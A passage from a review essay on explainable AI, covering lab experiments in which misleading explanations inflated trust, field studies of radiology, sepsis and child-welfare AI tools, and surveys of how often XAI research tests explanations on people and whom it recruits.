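| The model's actual rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| An explanation with race, gender and the two preferred features | 98.9% | 10% |
| An explanation with none of these four features | 97.3% | 70% |
| An explanation with only the two preferred features | 98.2% | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, so the percentages are imprecise, but the gap is too wide to dismiss. The students' written reasons also showed that most of them were checking for race and gender.

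The experiment measured stated trust with one yes-or-no question about a hypothetical deployment. Its advantage is that, unlike the robot study, it had a clear standard for "unwarranted" trust: students who saw the explanation trusted a model that students who saw its rules rejected.

This was a dark pattern built for an experiment, but a team could produce the same explanation without meaning to mislead anyone. The team might leave race out of a chart to avoid giving offense, or because another feature predicts the model's output just as well, and a reader would have no way to notice the omission.

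### Conflicting results

Bad explanations do not always increase trust. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether Eurovision Song Contest entries had won or lost. Some received "bogus" explanations, which sounded plausible but had little to do with how the AI worked. These people were less likely to follow the AI than those who got no explanation, and participants tended to stick with their own intuitions. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) ran an image-classification experiment and found that people who got weak explanations underestimated the system's accuracy. Such unwarranted distrust can lead people to reject good advice.

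One possible reason for the conflict is that people lose trust when they can see that an explanation is bad. Anyone can look at a picture and judge whether an explanation of its label makes sense, and most people have opinions about songs. The law students couldn't check which features the bail model used, and few people watching the robots could interpret the numbers. *Explaining the Unexplainable* (2024) raises a similar concern that explanations of wrong outputs may unintentionally mislead users, especially when they find it hard to judge whether the system is right.

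This idea fits most but not all of the results. The data scientists had the skills to recognize nonsensical explanations, but many still favored deployment. The studies also differ in their tasks, participants and measures, any of which could explain the disagreement.

An experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues provides more direct evidence on wrong advice. According to Kaur and colleagues, it found that showing people the inside of a model did not change how willing they were to follow it overall, but too much transparency could lead them to follow its mistakes by giving them too much information to process.

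A recent fact-checking experiment had milder results. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants who received explanations in plain language gave higher helpfulness ratings than participants who received none. The researchers had expected explanations of the AI's uncertainty to work better than explanations of its verdict, but found no difference. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which appears to describe the same experiment, adds that participants reported using the explanations 55.5% of the time when the AI was right and 48.1% when it was wrong. People can also use an explanation to reject a verdict, and one participant described using explanations to spot errors in the AI's logic, so the second figure doesn't measure over-reliance.

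Even a real increase in reliance on wrong advice can come with better decisions overall. In an invented example, an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. People follow 60% of its answers, whether right or wrong, and choose the opposite answer otherwise. Adding an explanation raises the share they follow to 80% for both right and wrong answers. They then follow 16 wrong answers instead of 12, but make 68 correct decisions instead of 56.

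| | Without the explanation | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed | 48 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
| Wrong answers followed | 12 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 56 of 100 | 68 of 100 |

The explanation made people more likely to follow the AI's advice without helping them tell good advice from bad, and accuracy rose because the AI is usually right. Whether this is an improvement overall depends on how serious the four extra mistakes are. A researcher who reported only "trust" or only "over-reliance" would miss part of the result.

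### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Ehsan and Riedl propose remedies in research, design and organizations, but do not test any of them in that paper. For research, they want more studies of how different people interpret explanations. The robot study is an example, and it found something the researchers had not expected, although finding a pitfall does not remove it.

They mainly propose designs that make people reflect on an explanation before accepting it. An interface could ask what would happen if one of the Q-values were different, or reveal the system's limits, as in seamful design. Ehsan and colleagues add "cognitive forcing functions", such as prompts and delays that interrupt quick judgments. They also suggest letting users expand a sentence to see the numbers behind it, so that users can interpret each in the context of the other. They acknowledge that constant interruptions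 make people less satisfied. Their study did not try any of these designs, and the earlier study of seamful design did not measure whether it corrected people's trust.

To test a remedy, Lakkaraju and Bastani let the six remaining law students explore the bail model interactively, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model, close to the result for students who saw its actual rules. This is promising, but six people is a very small sample, and the students already knew to ask about race. Users who don't suspect a problem may never ask the question that would reveal it.

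The same experiment casts doubt on a simpler remedy, warning people that the explanations show correlations and not causes. Most students who saw the misleading explanations trusted the model despite this warning, so it was clearly not enough. It may have helped a little, but the experiment couldn't test that because every participant was warned.

Ehsan and Riedl recommend that organizations offer "pitfall literacy" training, in which designers and users imagine what could go wrong. They cite research suggesting that teaching people about dark patterns encourages reflection and reduces harm. Ehsan and colleagues would also change how universities teach AI, and show users examples in which impressive numbers are gibberish. These ideas are reasonable, but the researchers list the effect of training among the open questions. Training will probably also help less with explanations like those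 for the bail model, which contained nothing that looked wrong.

### Predicting a pitfall

A skeptic could object that "pitfall" is a name for any unintended bad outcome, which makes it useless until the harm is done. Ehsan and Riedl largely concede this, writing that nobody yet knows enough to predict when or why an explanation will have such effects, and that pitfalls become apparent only after people have used the explanation. For now, the concept can prompt researchers to look for harm, but it doesn't help them predict where harm will occur.

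Other researchers have started on such a theory. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022) identifies likely failures based on the ideas people use to explain each other's behavior. Suppose a model labels a picture of an animal and generates the reason "because it eats meat". People will naturally assume that the model represents the animal's diet, but it may not. A team can spot this risk by reading the explanation before any user sees it.

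*A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022) goes further by making numerical predictions. It proposes that people project their own beliefs onto an AI, as they do with other people, and interpret its explanations based on those beliefs. In a user study, its estimates of how well people could predict the AI's behavior from an explanation closely matched participants' performance, with a rank correlation of 0.86. Participants also expected the AI to be right most of the time. If the theory holds more widely, a wrong answer should be most dangerous when its explanation resembles the one the user would have given. A team could look for such cases in its test data.

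To make a testable prediction, a team has to specify in advance which part of an explanation will mislead which users, and what they will wrongly believe or do. For the robots, the prediction might be that AI students will trust numbers regardless of their content. The team could randomly give some students labeled Q-values, others the same values in shuffled order, and others no numbers. It would then ask them to predict the robot's next move and to decide whether to send it across the lava or use a slower, safer route. If students given shuffled numbers were as willing to send the robot across the lava as those given labeled Q-values, but worse at predicting its moves, the team would have found the pitfall it predicted. If they were less willing to send it, the prediction would be wrong, and the team would have to look for another cause of the misplaced trust.

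## Field studies of explanation in deployed systems

Participants in the robot and salad experiments could take their time, and their mistakes harmed no one. People who use an AI system at work have other cases waiting, rules about what they may decide, and colleagues who will ask them to justify their decisions. A mistake can harm a patient or a child. These conditions influence whether people read an explanation, so researchers have to watch them at work to learn how explanations affect what they do.

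*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) points out that most research on how people make decisions with AI consists of isolated experiments, in laboratories or on crowdsourcing websites. It argues for ethnography, in which researchers spend a long time among the people they study, because organizational pressure, lack of time and scarce resources shape how a child welfare agency makes decisions.

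Observation can also reveal what a survey might miss. In the radiology study described next, doctors in all three departments routinely opened the AI's results, so a survey would probably have counted them all as users, but in two of the departments the results rarely changed a diagnosis.

### Three radiology departments

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied 40 radiologists at a large American teaching hospital they call Urbanside. Starting in January 2019, they spent ten months and more than 500 hours watching the radiologists work, and took notes on over 1,000 cases. They also held 33 interviews, 21 of them informal conversations during work or short breaks. Because the radiologists teach students while they work, they often explained their reasoning aloud without being asked.

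Each department had a neural-network AI tool with good published results, but none of the tools provided reasons for its output. The radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at the tool's output, and in every department the opinion differed from the output more often than it matched.

| | Chest | Breast | Pediatric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Find lung nodules and judge whether they may be cancer | Find abnormal tissue and judge whether it may be cancer | Estimate the maturity of a child's bones |
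| Evidence | CT scans in thin slices, with adjustable contrast | Eight mammogram views, sometimes ultrasound | One x-ray of the hand and a textbook of standard images |
| What the tool showed | A circle around each suspected nodule | A shape on each suspected cancer | An age in years and months, and "normal" or "abnormal" |
| Radiologists' doubt before seeing it | High | High | Lower |
| What they did with it | Investigated it and often changed their diagnosis | Mostly dismissed it | Rarely used it |

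A nodule appears on a CT scan as a small white spot, but so do hundreds of pieces of normal tissue and bone. When the tool circled a spot that a chest radiologist had not picked out, she zoomed in and scrolled through the neighboring slices. A spot that continues from slice to slice is probably a blood vessel, while one that ends abruptly may be a nodule. She also changed the contrast and looked at the patient's earlier scans. One doctor, given three unexpected circles, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. Another looked into two and concluded they were normal parts of the bones.

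Lebovitz and colleagues call these steps "AI interrogation practices". The name is slightly misleading, because the radiologists were examining the patient's lung and learned nothing about the network. They could decide whether a circle was right without knowing why the tool had drawn it, and this was enough for their purposes. They became more certain of their diagnoses. When the tool failed to load one afternoon, a radiologist messaged and then phoned a technician to ask for its results before reluctantly writing her report without them.

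The breast radiologists each saw more than 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on most cases. They glanced at the tool's marks and usually dismissed them as false alarms. "It's not worth my time to evaluate it," one said. They also ignored the tool when it didn't mark an area that worried them. One radiologist explained that they couldn't cancel a biopsy just because the tool classified the area as normal.

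The pediatric radiologists had been enthusiastic about their tool, since matching an x-ray to a set of standard images seemed an ideal job for a computer. They estimated bone age to the nearest year, but the tool gave answers such as "11 years 8 months", and they did not know how it could be so precise. When they disagreed with it, they could only look at the same x-ray and the same textbook again, and they rarely changed their minds.

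Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that the departments differed because of whether the tool relieved the radiologists' doubts, how much time they had, and how much other evidence they could consult. The kind of doubt probably mattered too. Chest radiologists worried most about overlooking a nodule and had fairly explicit criteria for judging one once they had found it, so a circle marking a possible nodule helped them. Breast radiologists had more trouble deciding whether an abnormal area was cancer, and a shape without an explanation did little to help them decide. Three departments are too few to separate these explanations, especially since the tools and diseases also differed.

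Some of the disagreement over bone age may not have mattered. In published tests, the tool and pediatric radiologists agreed on whether a result was normal or abnormal in over 95% of cases. Each age has a range of normal results, so a radiologist's estimate of eight and a half and the tool's estimate of almost ten could both be normal for the same child. The radiologists seem to have been troubled mainly by differences in the exact age.

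An explanation of the model could have helped these radiologists. They gave most weight to the finger bones and wondered whether the tool was using the wrist, in which case, one said, they might disagree with it. Lebovitz and colleagues learned from published papers that the tool's algorithm could produce maps of the areas that mattered most to each result, but Urbanside had not installed this feature. A map would have answered the radiologists' question, although a reassuring map can also lead people to trust a tool more than they should.

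Nobody knows whether the breast radiologists were wrong to ignore their tool. In one case, a radiologist called a patient back because of an area the tool had not marked, and a week later a colleague looked at the new images and judged it benign. Trusting the tool might have spared the patient a second visit. But the researchers had no long-term health records, so they could not tell how often the tool was right in such cases. They also warn that radiologists who regularly accept a tool's results may reproduce its errors, so the chest department's engagement with the tool does not prove that diagnoses improved.

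### Sepsis Watch and the nurses who made it work

The Urbanside radiologists could look at the AI's results themselves, but emergency physicians at Duke University's hospital heard about the output of a system called Sepsis Watch from a nurse over the phone. Sepsis is an abnormal reaction to infection that can lead to organ failure. About one in five patients admitted to the hospital developed it, and about one in ten of those died during their stay. Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019) describe in *The Human Body is a Black Box* how they built the system and put it to use over two and a half years. An anthropologist with separate funding did 27 interviews and observed clinical work for more than 30 hours.

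A deep learning model calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every hour. A nurse on the rapid response team monitors the results on an iPad, where patients with a risk above 60% appear in red and those who already meet the criteria for sepsis appear in black. The nurse calls the emergency physician about each of these patients, and the physician decides whether to treat. This arrangement was a response to an earlier alert in the electronic records, which popped up over 100 times a day for some patients. Staff canceled 86% of those notifications.

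The team made no deliberate effort to explain the scores. Regulators promote the same treatment for sepsis whatever its cause, so the physician's next step doesn't depend on why the score is high. Experts also disagree about how to define sepsis, which makes it hard to say what a correct explanation would contain. Sendak and colleagues add that doctors rely on blood tests every day without knowing exactly how the laboratory produces the results.

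The comparison with blood tests supports careful validation more than it supports omitting explanations. Doctors know how often a standard test is wrong, and regulators check laboratories, but Sendak and colleagues acknowledge that the rules for machine learning in healthcare were still at an early stage. A blood test also measures something specific, whereas the risk score combines a patient's medical history with all their repeated measurements, so a physician who doubts it has no obvious place to start looking for a mistake.

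The team tried to earn trust in other ways. They trained the model on the hospital's own patients, ran the system for three months before launch with only four clinical experts looking at it, and presented its successes and failures at staff meetings. They registered a clinical trial in advance, discussed turning the system off if care did not improve, and appointed an outside board to monitor safety. With clinicians, they also wrote a one-page "Model Facts" sheet, based partly on drug labels. The sheet warns against using the model in intensive care without further evaluation and states that the model gives no rationale for high scores.

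The sheet also reports how well the model separates patients. In a test on six months of emergency visits, the area under the curve was 0.943. This means that if one picks a patient who developed sepsis and one who did not, the first has about a 94% chance of having the higher score. But only 20% of the patients above the 60% threshold turned out to have sepsis. An invented example shows how both figures can be true. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients are about to develop sepsis, and the model flags 16 of them along with 64 of the other 980:

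$$\frac{16}{16 + 64} = 20\%$$

The model flagged most of the patients with sepsis and only about 7% of the others, yet four out of five flagged patients don't have sepsis. So a physician who gets a call about a patient marked red has good reason to ask questions.

*AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, a magazine article about the system, reports that some physicians reacted to the nurses' warnings with indifference or suspicion. When physicians asked why the AI had flagged a patient, the nurse Dina Sarro said, "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm."

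The nurses dealt with this by opening the patient's chart before they called. The design team had not planned this step. It let the nurse describe the patient's whole condition and answer the physician's questions, and one interviewee called it "due diligence". Sendak and colleagues conclude that a model's outputs do not need to be explainable but that clinical decisions do need reasons, and that getting from an output to those reasons takes a lot of work.

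In effect, the nurse gave a post-hoc explanation. She had no access to the model's reasoning, so she could not explain the score, but she could tell the physician which findings in the chart pointed to sepsis. Such an explanation is honest as long as both treat it as evidence about the patient. It also gives the physician a second source of information, which a list of the model's most important features would not. However, a nurse who opens a chart because of an alert may notice mainly the findings that support it.

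In Data & Society's *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins call this kind of effort "repair work". They argue that a new AI system breaks existing social arrangements, which someone has to repair before the technology can work as intended. At Duke, the rapid response nurses did most of this repair. PS News (2023) reports that a major problem was the challenge to the established hierarchy between doctors and nurses, and that one way around it was to cover several patients in a single call. According to Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair*, which presents a talk with Sarro and a manager of the project, nurses also used what they knew about the team's schedules. They had to work out when and how to give a busy physician unrequested information, which Elish and Watkins count as emotional labor.

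Elish and Watkins say this work is often hidden and undervalued. A hospital that bought the same model without allowing for the nurses' time might get much worse results and blame the algorithm. Bailey and colleagues (2020) raise a related problem in an ethnography of two English hospitals that introduced an algorithm for acute kidney injury. They found that coordinating work around an algorithm can obscure the work of caring for patients and orient an organization toward the algorithm instead of people.

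The nurses' role also makes it hard to know what helped patients. A call from an experienced nurse who has just read the chart might improve care even if the score that prompted it were mediocre. Elish and Watkins wonder about this, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of their report. Sendak and colleagues, who were evaluating their own system, had no results on patients' health because the trial was still under way when they wrote. They observed that clinicians may have trusted the model too much early in the pilot and adjusted later, but they gave no figures for either stage.

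### A feature list that few clinicians explored

In *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) studied the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a sepsis system that, unlike the one at Duke, offered clinicians model explanations. Between October 2018 and April 2019, they interviewed 13 physicians and seven nurses at a 285-bed community hospital in the northeastern United States, all of whom had used TREWS for at least six months.

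When TREWS raised an alert, its page listed the measurements in the model and put a star next to the most important ones. To choose the stars, the software replaced one value at a time with the average for all patients and recalculated the risk:

$$I_j = \left| f(x_1, \dots, x_j, \dots, x_n) - f(x_1, \dots, \bar{x}_j, \dots, x_n) \right|$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x_j$ is the patient's value for one measurement and $\bar{x}_j$ is the average. If replacing a patient's heart rate with the average changed the predicted risk a lot, heart rate got a star.

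Clinicians had little time to explore these importance measures. Few understood the model, and some wrongly assumed that it checked whether each measurement had crossed a fixed threshold. Clinicians also did not think that understanding its logic in an individual case would change their decisions. In contrast, when the Toronto intensive-care clinicians imagined such an alarm, they all called it essential to know which factors lay behind the prediction. The TREWS clinicians may still have used the list to look up a patient's measurements, which they could do without any interest in the stars.

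Staff learned how the system behaved by watching it with different kinds of patients. They trusted it partly because colleagues or department heads recommended it and because they had seen how the developers tested it. One emergency physician wanted to know whether the patients in the validation study resembled his own. Staff could question the developers and ask for changes, and one said that using a tool means "applying the judgment of the creators of that tool". Pathologists asked similar questions before using their assistant.

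The timing of alerts probably contributed a great deal. After early feedback from clinicians, the developers made TREWS wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before raising an alert. This gave up some advance warning, but it let physicians go to the bedside and see something wrong. Henry and colleagues suggest that physicians could reject the system if its alerts came too early to verify. A hospital that wants earlier alerts will need other evidence to support them. The clinicians mentioned trial results or seeing patients get sick after someone had dismissed an alert.

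TREWS also benefited from comparison with the previous alert, which clinicians remembered as irritating and repetitive. Across five hospitals and two years, clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of TREWS alerts, and 38% of the evaluated alerts turned out to be sepsis. Most of the evaluated alerts were therefore false, but other hospitals had found that fewer than 20% of alerts like the old one were correct. Clinicians might have been less forgiving of TREWS if it had been their first sepsis alert.

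The study relies on what clinicians said in interviews. They insisted that an alert could make them consider sepsis without "swaying" their judgment, but people are poorly placed to know this about themselves. Several worried about colleagues who relied on tools instead of thinking for themselves, and one had seen it happen. The researchers did not observe anyone responding to an alert, and everyone they interviewed had used the system for months, so the study leaves out people who avoided it. One affiliation on the paper is a company, Bayesian Health.

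### Screening reports of child abuse

Unlike a physician who doubts a sepsis alert and can examine the patient, a child welfare hotline worker has to decide about a family she has never met. Workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since 2016. *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), by the county's Department of Human Services, describes how a call screener handles a report of suspected abuse or neglect. The screener checks the information with the person who made the report and against official records, adds any other relevant members of the household, and then generates a risk score.

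According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), the county wanted the score because workers cannot systematically weigh all the hundreds of pieces of information in the records about a family's demographics, criminal history and earlier contact with child welfare. The tool condenses this information into one number for the likelihood of bad outcomes in the following months. The worker then decides whether to send an investigator, and county guidelines strongly encourage an investigation for the highest scores.

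Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, interviewed the county's workers and used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch people work and ask questions about what they see. Workers relied on what they knew about a case that the model did not capture, and on their beliefs about what the tool could and could not do. Organizational pressures and incentives also influenced them, as did knowing that the tool predicted something other than what they had to decide.

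A worker might, for example, recognize a string of reports as part of a custody dispute, when the records show only repeated reports about a family. She can correct for this without any explanation of the model, but she can't easily tell whether the score already reflects the same fact. If she lowers her estimate because a report looks malicious, and the score is already low for a related reason, she has counted the same evidence twice.

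*Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022), by the same team, reports that the workers had little or no chance to learn about the tool or how to work with it effectively. They built their own accounts of what raised or lowered the score. Guesses based on watching a tool can be useful, but they can also be mistaken. For example, a worker who notices that large families tend to get high scores may conclude that the tool counts people, when the reason may be that large families have more past records.

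Workers were also unsure how to combine the score with their own judgment. The county had designed the tool to predict long-term risk because workers concentrate on a child's immediate safety. A child who is safe tonight can still be at high risk over the next year, so a high score next to a mild allegation might be a sensible warning rather than a mistake. A worker could not learn this from a list of the features behind the score, and a few sentences about what the score predicts would have been more useful.

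Even so, the workers did not always follow the tool. A technical fault caused it to display some wrong scores, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found that workers were less likely to follow these than correct ones, even when overriding the score required a supervisor's approval. This evidence is unusually good because it compares real decisions with scores known to be wrong. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) compared workers' decisions with what the tool alone would have decided. The gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children's cases was 9% with the workers and would have been 20% without them. The results on accuracy were more mixed.

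Child welfare workers also get less feedback than hospital staff. *Better Together* (2025), a field experiment on a similar tool, notes that when a team decides not to investigate, the family often never learns that anyone reported them. Apart from a visit or an offer of services to some of these families, the agency has no further contact. Unless someone makes another report, the team may never learn that it was wrong. A hotline worker could therefore use a tool for years and still have a poor idea of how often it misses a child in danger, while the TREWS clinicians could learn about their system's mistakes over a few months.

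### What people relied on instead of explanations

| System | Explanation of the model | How people judged the output | Chance to learn who was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest CT tool | None | Examined the circled tissue and earlier scans | Limited |
| Sepsis Watch | None for individual scores | Nurses read charts and discussed patients with physicians | Fairly good |
| TREWS | Stars beside important measurements | Examined patients; drew on experience and colleagues | Fairly good |
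| Allegheny screening tool | Little or none | Used knowledge of the case and guesses about the score | Poor |

In all four cases, people used an AI system without understanding how it had reached a particular output. This is good evidence that trust can develop without model explanations, but much weaker evidence that explanations would not have helped, because three of the systems offered few or none. Only TREWS gave clinicians an explanation they could ignore, and it was fairly crude.

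Good test results alone were not enough to make a tool influential. An AI research leader at Urbanside told Lebovitz and colleagues that users need no explanation as long as a tool performs well, but two of the three radiology tools had little influence even though all three had strong published results. The Duke and TREWS clinicians seem to have cared more about tests on patients like their own and about whether they knew the people vouching for the system. In the child welfare agency, workers did not have to trust the tool to use it, because the rules pushed them toward investigating the cases with the highest scores, whatever they thought of the scores. *Implementing algorithmic decision making tools in child welfare*, a study of two other screening projects in county agencies, likewise found that staff's opinions of a tool's usefulness depended on how the agency introduced it, internal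 communication and each person's role.

Explanations of the model may matter most to people who have no other good way to check its output. The chest radiologists could look at the lung and the TREWS physicians could visit the patient, and neither group depended on knowing the model's reasons. The pediatric radiologists had only one x-ray, and the hotline workers had only a phone call and some records, so both groups spent much more effort guessing what their tools were doing. The breast radiologists fit this pattern less well, because they had other evidence but not enough time to use it. An explanation would have needed to save them time, and they would probably have ignored one more thing to read for each of 100 patients, as they did the tool's marks.

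*Critical Engagement* (2025) argues on philosophical grounds that medical practitioners should be able to understand how a model arrives at its recommendations, because comparing the model's reasons with their own helps them decide whether to change their minds and improves their practice. The chest radiologists show that people can engage critically with a result without knowing the reasons for it, but they learned only which spots they had missed. If the tool had detected a tissue feature that radiologists overlook, they could not have learned what it was.

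These studies cover one radiology organization, one university hospital, one community hospital and one county, all in the United States. Each organization changed several things at once when it introduced its system, including training, staffing and rules. Clinicians who adopted TREWS, for example, also got rid of an alert they disliked. Nobody can therefore tell how much any explanation contributed to a system's adoption, and adoption does not measure whether decisions were good. The systems produced marks, numbers and alerts, which a user can check one at a time. A generative tool that summarizes a whole patient record gives a clinician many claims to check, which could take as long as reading the record.

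*Better Together* comes closer to measuring whether a tool improves decisions. It compared child protection teams with and without access to the tool and reported fewer hospitalizations for child injuries when teams had access. Because it tested the tool as a whole, it doesn't show whether explaining the tool's score would have helped the teams do even better.

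## Who takes part in explainability research

Researchers spent months in the hospitals and the child welfare agency, but many XAI papers involve no contact with users. Reviewers have tried to measure how common this is by counting papers, and their counts also show who takes part when studies do include people.

### How many papers test explanations on people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a professional librarian for three months to search Scopus, a large database of research. They left out review articles, workshop papers and anything not in English, then proceeded in three steps:

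1. They searched titles and abstracts for "XAI" and for phrases such as "explainable AI" or "interpretable machine learning". This produced 18,254 papers.
2. They kept the papers whose title or abstract also contained a phrase such as "human evaluation", "user feedback" or "user interview". Only 253 remained.
3. Three people with a background in XAI scored each of these. They set aside 16 as off topic, such as philosophical arguments. Of the other 237, 128 had tested their explanations on people and 109 had not.

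The title's figure comes from dividing 128 by 18,254, which gives 0.7%.

To qualify, a paper had to report an experiment in which people tested the proposed method. Papers did not qualify if they only compared the method's output with labels people had written earlier, trained the system on human data, or claimed that the design was inherently explainable. Papers with poor tests still qualified. Some asked participants only a yes-or-no question about whether they found the method explainable, or compared it with a rival explanation that contained grammatical errors. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part.

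The headline is questionable because the reviewers never scored the other 18,001 papers. They assumed that none of these had tested explanations on people, because the abstracts lacked certain phrases. Those phrases did not include "user study", a standard name for this kind of research, so a paper whose abstract mentioned only "a user study with 43 participants" would have been excluded at the second step.

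An earlier review confirms that the search missed many papers. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, did include "user study" in their search and found 220 such papers published by July 2022. Their definition was somewhat looser, including any study that asked people about AI explanations, but their search covered almost three fewer years of research.

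The 0.7% is therefore a minimum. If one in 20 of the unscored papers contained a user study, the true share would be

$$\frac{128 + 0.05 \times 18{,}001}{18{,}254} \approx 5.6\%$$

Suh and colleagues anticipated this objection and replied that even a tenfold error would raise the figure only to 7%. This is fair, but they could have checked by reading a random sample of the rejected papers. If a sample of 1,000 contained no user studies, the share of all rejected papers with user studies would very likely be below 0.3%, and the title's claim would hold.

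### Which papers need a user study

Many papers about explainable AI don't offer an explanation method for others to use. For example, a researcher might use SHAP to learn which features of a region predict poverty. Suh and colleagues accept that such work may not need a broad test of whether people understand the explanations. They believe it makes up a small minority of the field but did not measure its share.

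In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) reviewed a narrower set of papers. They searched paper titles from 12 leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2020 and identified 312 papers that introduced a new explanation method. According to Suh and colleagues, the review found that one in five of these papers evaluated the method with users, while one in three offered only anecdotal evidence.

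| Papers counted | Number | Share that involved people |
|---|---|---|
| All XAI papers found in Scopus | 18,254 | At least 0.7% |
| Those on topic whose abstracts mention human testing | 237 | 54% |
| New methods at 12 AI conferences, 2014–2020 | 312 | About 20% |

The 20% figure is the best estimate of how often the inventors of an explanation method test it on people. But it may be out of date, and it excludes HCI conferences, where user studies are probably more common.

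Whether 20% is too low depends on what the other papers claimed. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argued that an evaluation should match the claimed contribution. They described three levels of evaluation: experts do their real task with the system's help, such as doctors making diagnoses; lay people do a simplified version of the task; or researchers calculate a formal measure, such as the size of a decision tree, without recruiting participants. *Explanation from Specification* (2020) quotes their view that the last level suits types of model that researchers have already validated. For instance, researchers who develop a faster way of building short decision trees could rely on earlier evidence that people can read them.

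Some claims also can't be tested by asking users. The people who rated the *Frogger* rationales had no way to tell whether these matched the agent's reasons. Nauta and colleagues therefore argue that correctness, meaning faithfulness to the model, and coherence, meaning plausibility to the reader, need separate tests. They also cite the argument that small changes in a method's settings can produce thousands of different explanations, far more than participants could assess.

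Suh and colleagues compare an explanation to a signal, whose sender needs confirmation that someone received and understood it. They add that a pharmaceutical company would never distribute a drug based only on simulations and mouse trials. The drug comparison supports testing an explanation on doctors before a hospital relies on it or anyone claims that doctors understand it. But researchers do publish mouse trials, so the comparison doesn't support requiring a user study in every paper about an algorithm.

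None of these reviews can show how far HCXAI changed practice. Peters and Carman collected 46 user studies from 2020 and 84 from 2021, but they did not calculate what share of XAI research these made up, and the field was growing quickly anyway. Suh and colleagues found that 11 of their 253 papers cited Miller's criticism of researchers who rely on intuition. Six of the 11 had tested their explanations on people, about the same proportion as in the rest of the set.

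### What the user studies measured

The most detailed account of how researchers ran these studies is a survey by Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), also titled *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*. They reviewed 97 papers from nine HCI and AI conferences over five years, before chatbots based on large language models became common. They sorted the studies' measures into trust, understanding, usability and the joint performance of people and AI.

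Researchers measured trust by questionnaire or by how often participants agreed with the model. They often measured understanding by asking participants whether they understood, but many also gave them tasks with right answers. The examples below apply these tasks to the invented bank model that scores income and late payments.

| Task | Example |
|---|---|
| Predict the model's output | "Will the model approve this applicant?" |
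| Compare cases | "Which of these three applicants will score highest?" |
| Change a case to get a given output | "Edit this application so that the model approves it." |
| Identify the features used | "Does the model use the applicant's age?" |
| Predict the effect of a change | "Does a higher income raise the score?" |
| Predict failures | "Is the model likely to be wrong about this applicant?" |

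The task participants are given can change a study's result. Rong and colleagues cite a study that found differences when participants were asked to change a case, but not when they were asked to predict the output. They recommend using both self-reports and observed behavior, because the two are often only weakly related.

Just over half the studies showed each participant only one version of the system. Some of these had more than 1,000 participants. Studies with professionals were much smaller. One had 14 medical professionals and another had five radiologists. Lay people are easier to recruit online, so the largest samples tend to consist of them rather than professionals such as hospital staff.

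Rong and colleagues sorted the 97 papers by whether they reported a positive effect. They found that explanations tended to improve people's sense of understanding, but had mixed effects on actual understanding and on trust. Sorting papers this way gives a study of 20 people the same weight as one of 1,000, and a small study can easily miss a real effect.

Later reviews, including *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) and *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), focus on particular areas.

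### Where the participants come from

Peters and Carman (2024), in *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, examined 206 user studies published between 2012 and July 2022 to find out how many had participants from outside "WEIRD" (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) countries. WEIRD countries have about 12% of the world's population.

Almost half the papers (99) did not report participants' country or region. Of the 107 that did, 53 included people from the United States, 13 from the UK and 12 from Germany. Five included people from China, four from India and one from Africa. The researchers also recorded whether each paper drew conclusions about people beyond those it had studied:

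| Participants' countries | Papers | Papers with broad conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Only WEIRD | 87 | 63 |
| Only non-WEIRD | 9 | 5 |
| Both | 11 | 7 |
| Total | 107 | 75 |

The figures on participants are reliable, but the figures on conclusions depend on a strict rule. Peters and Carman counted a paper as drawing broad conclusions if it contained even one broad statement, and the tense of a verb could determine whether a statement was broad. For example, they classified the statement that users "are more interested in solutions to errors" than in why the errors happened as broad, but they would have accepted "were". A researcher who writes "users prefer" may mean only the users in the study, so the only fault in some of the 75 papers may be loose wording.

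Peters and Carman reply that researchers who had good reasons to generalize should have given them, and in 193 of the 206 papers there was no sign that the researchers had considered cultural differences. This is a stronger argument than the count of broad statements. Their 2023 paper, based on the same search, similarly found that 194 of 220 studies included no reason for their sample size.

Of 34 literature reviews of user studies, 32 did not comment on the studies' reliance on Western participants, and 28 made broad claims about people themselves. Peters and Carman cite as an example Miller's remark that people rarely expect an explanation to give the complete cause of an event. Many HCXAI researchers have treated this principle, that explanations are selected, as a fact about people in general.

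### Research in the Global South

In *Making AI Explainable in the Global South* (2022), Okolo, Dell and Vashistha looked for explainable AI (XAI) research about poorer regions of the world. They searched three sources in late 2021, combining eight terms for XAI with 24 terms such as "developing countries", "farmers" and "India". After removing duplicates and irrelevant papers, they had 16 left, all from 2019 to 2021. Google Scholar listed about 18,000 XAI papers for the same three years.

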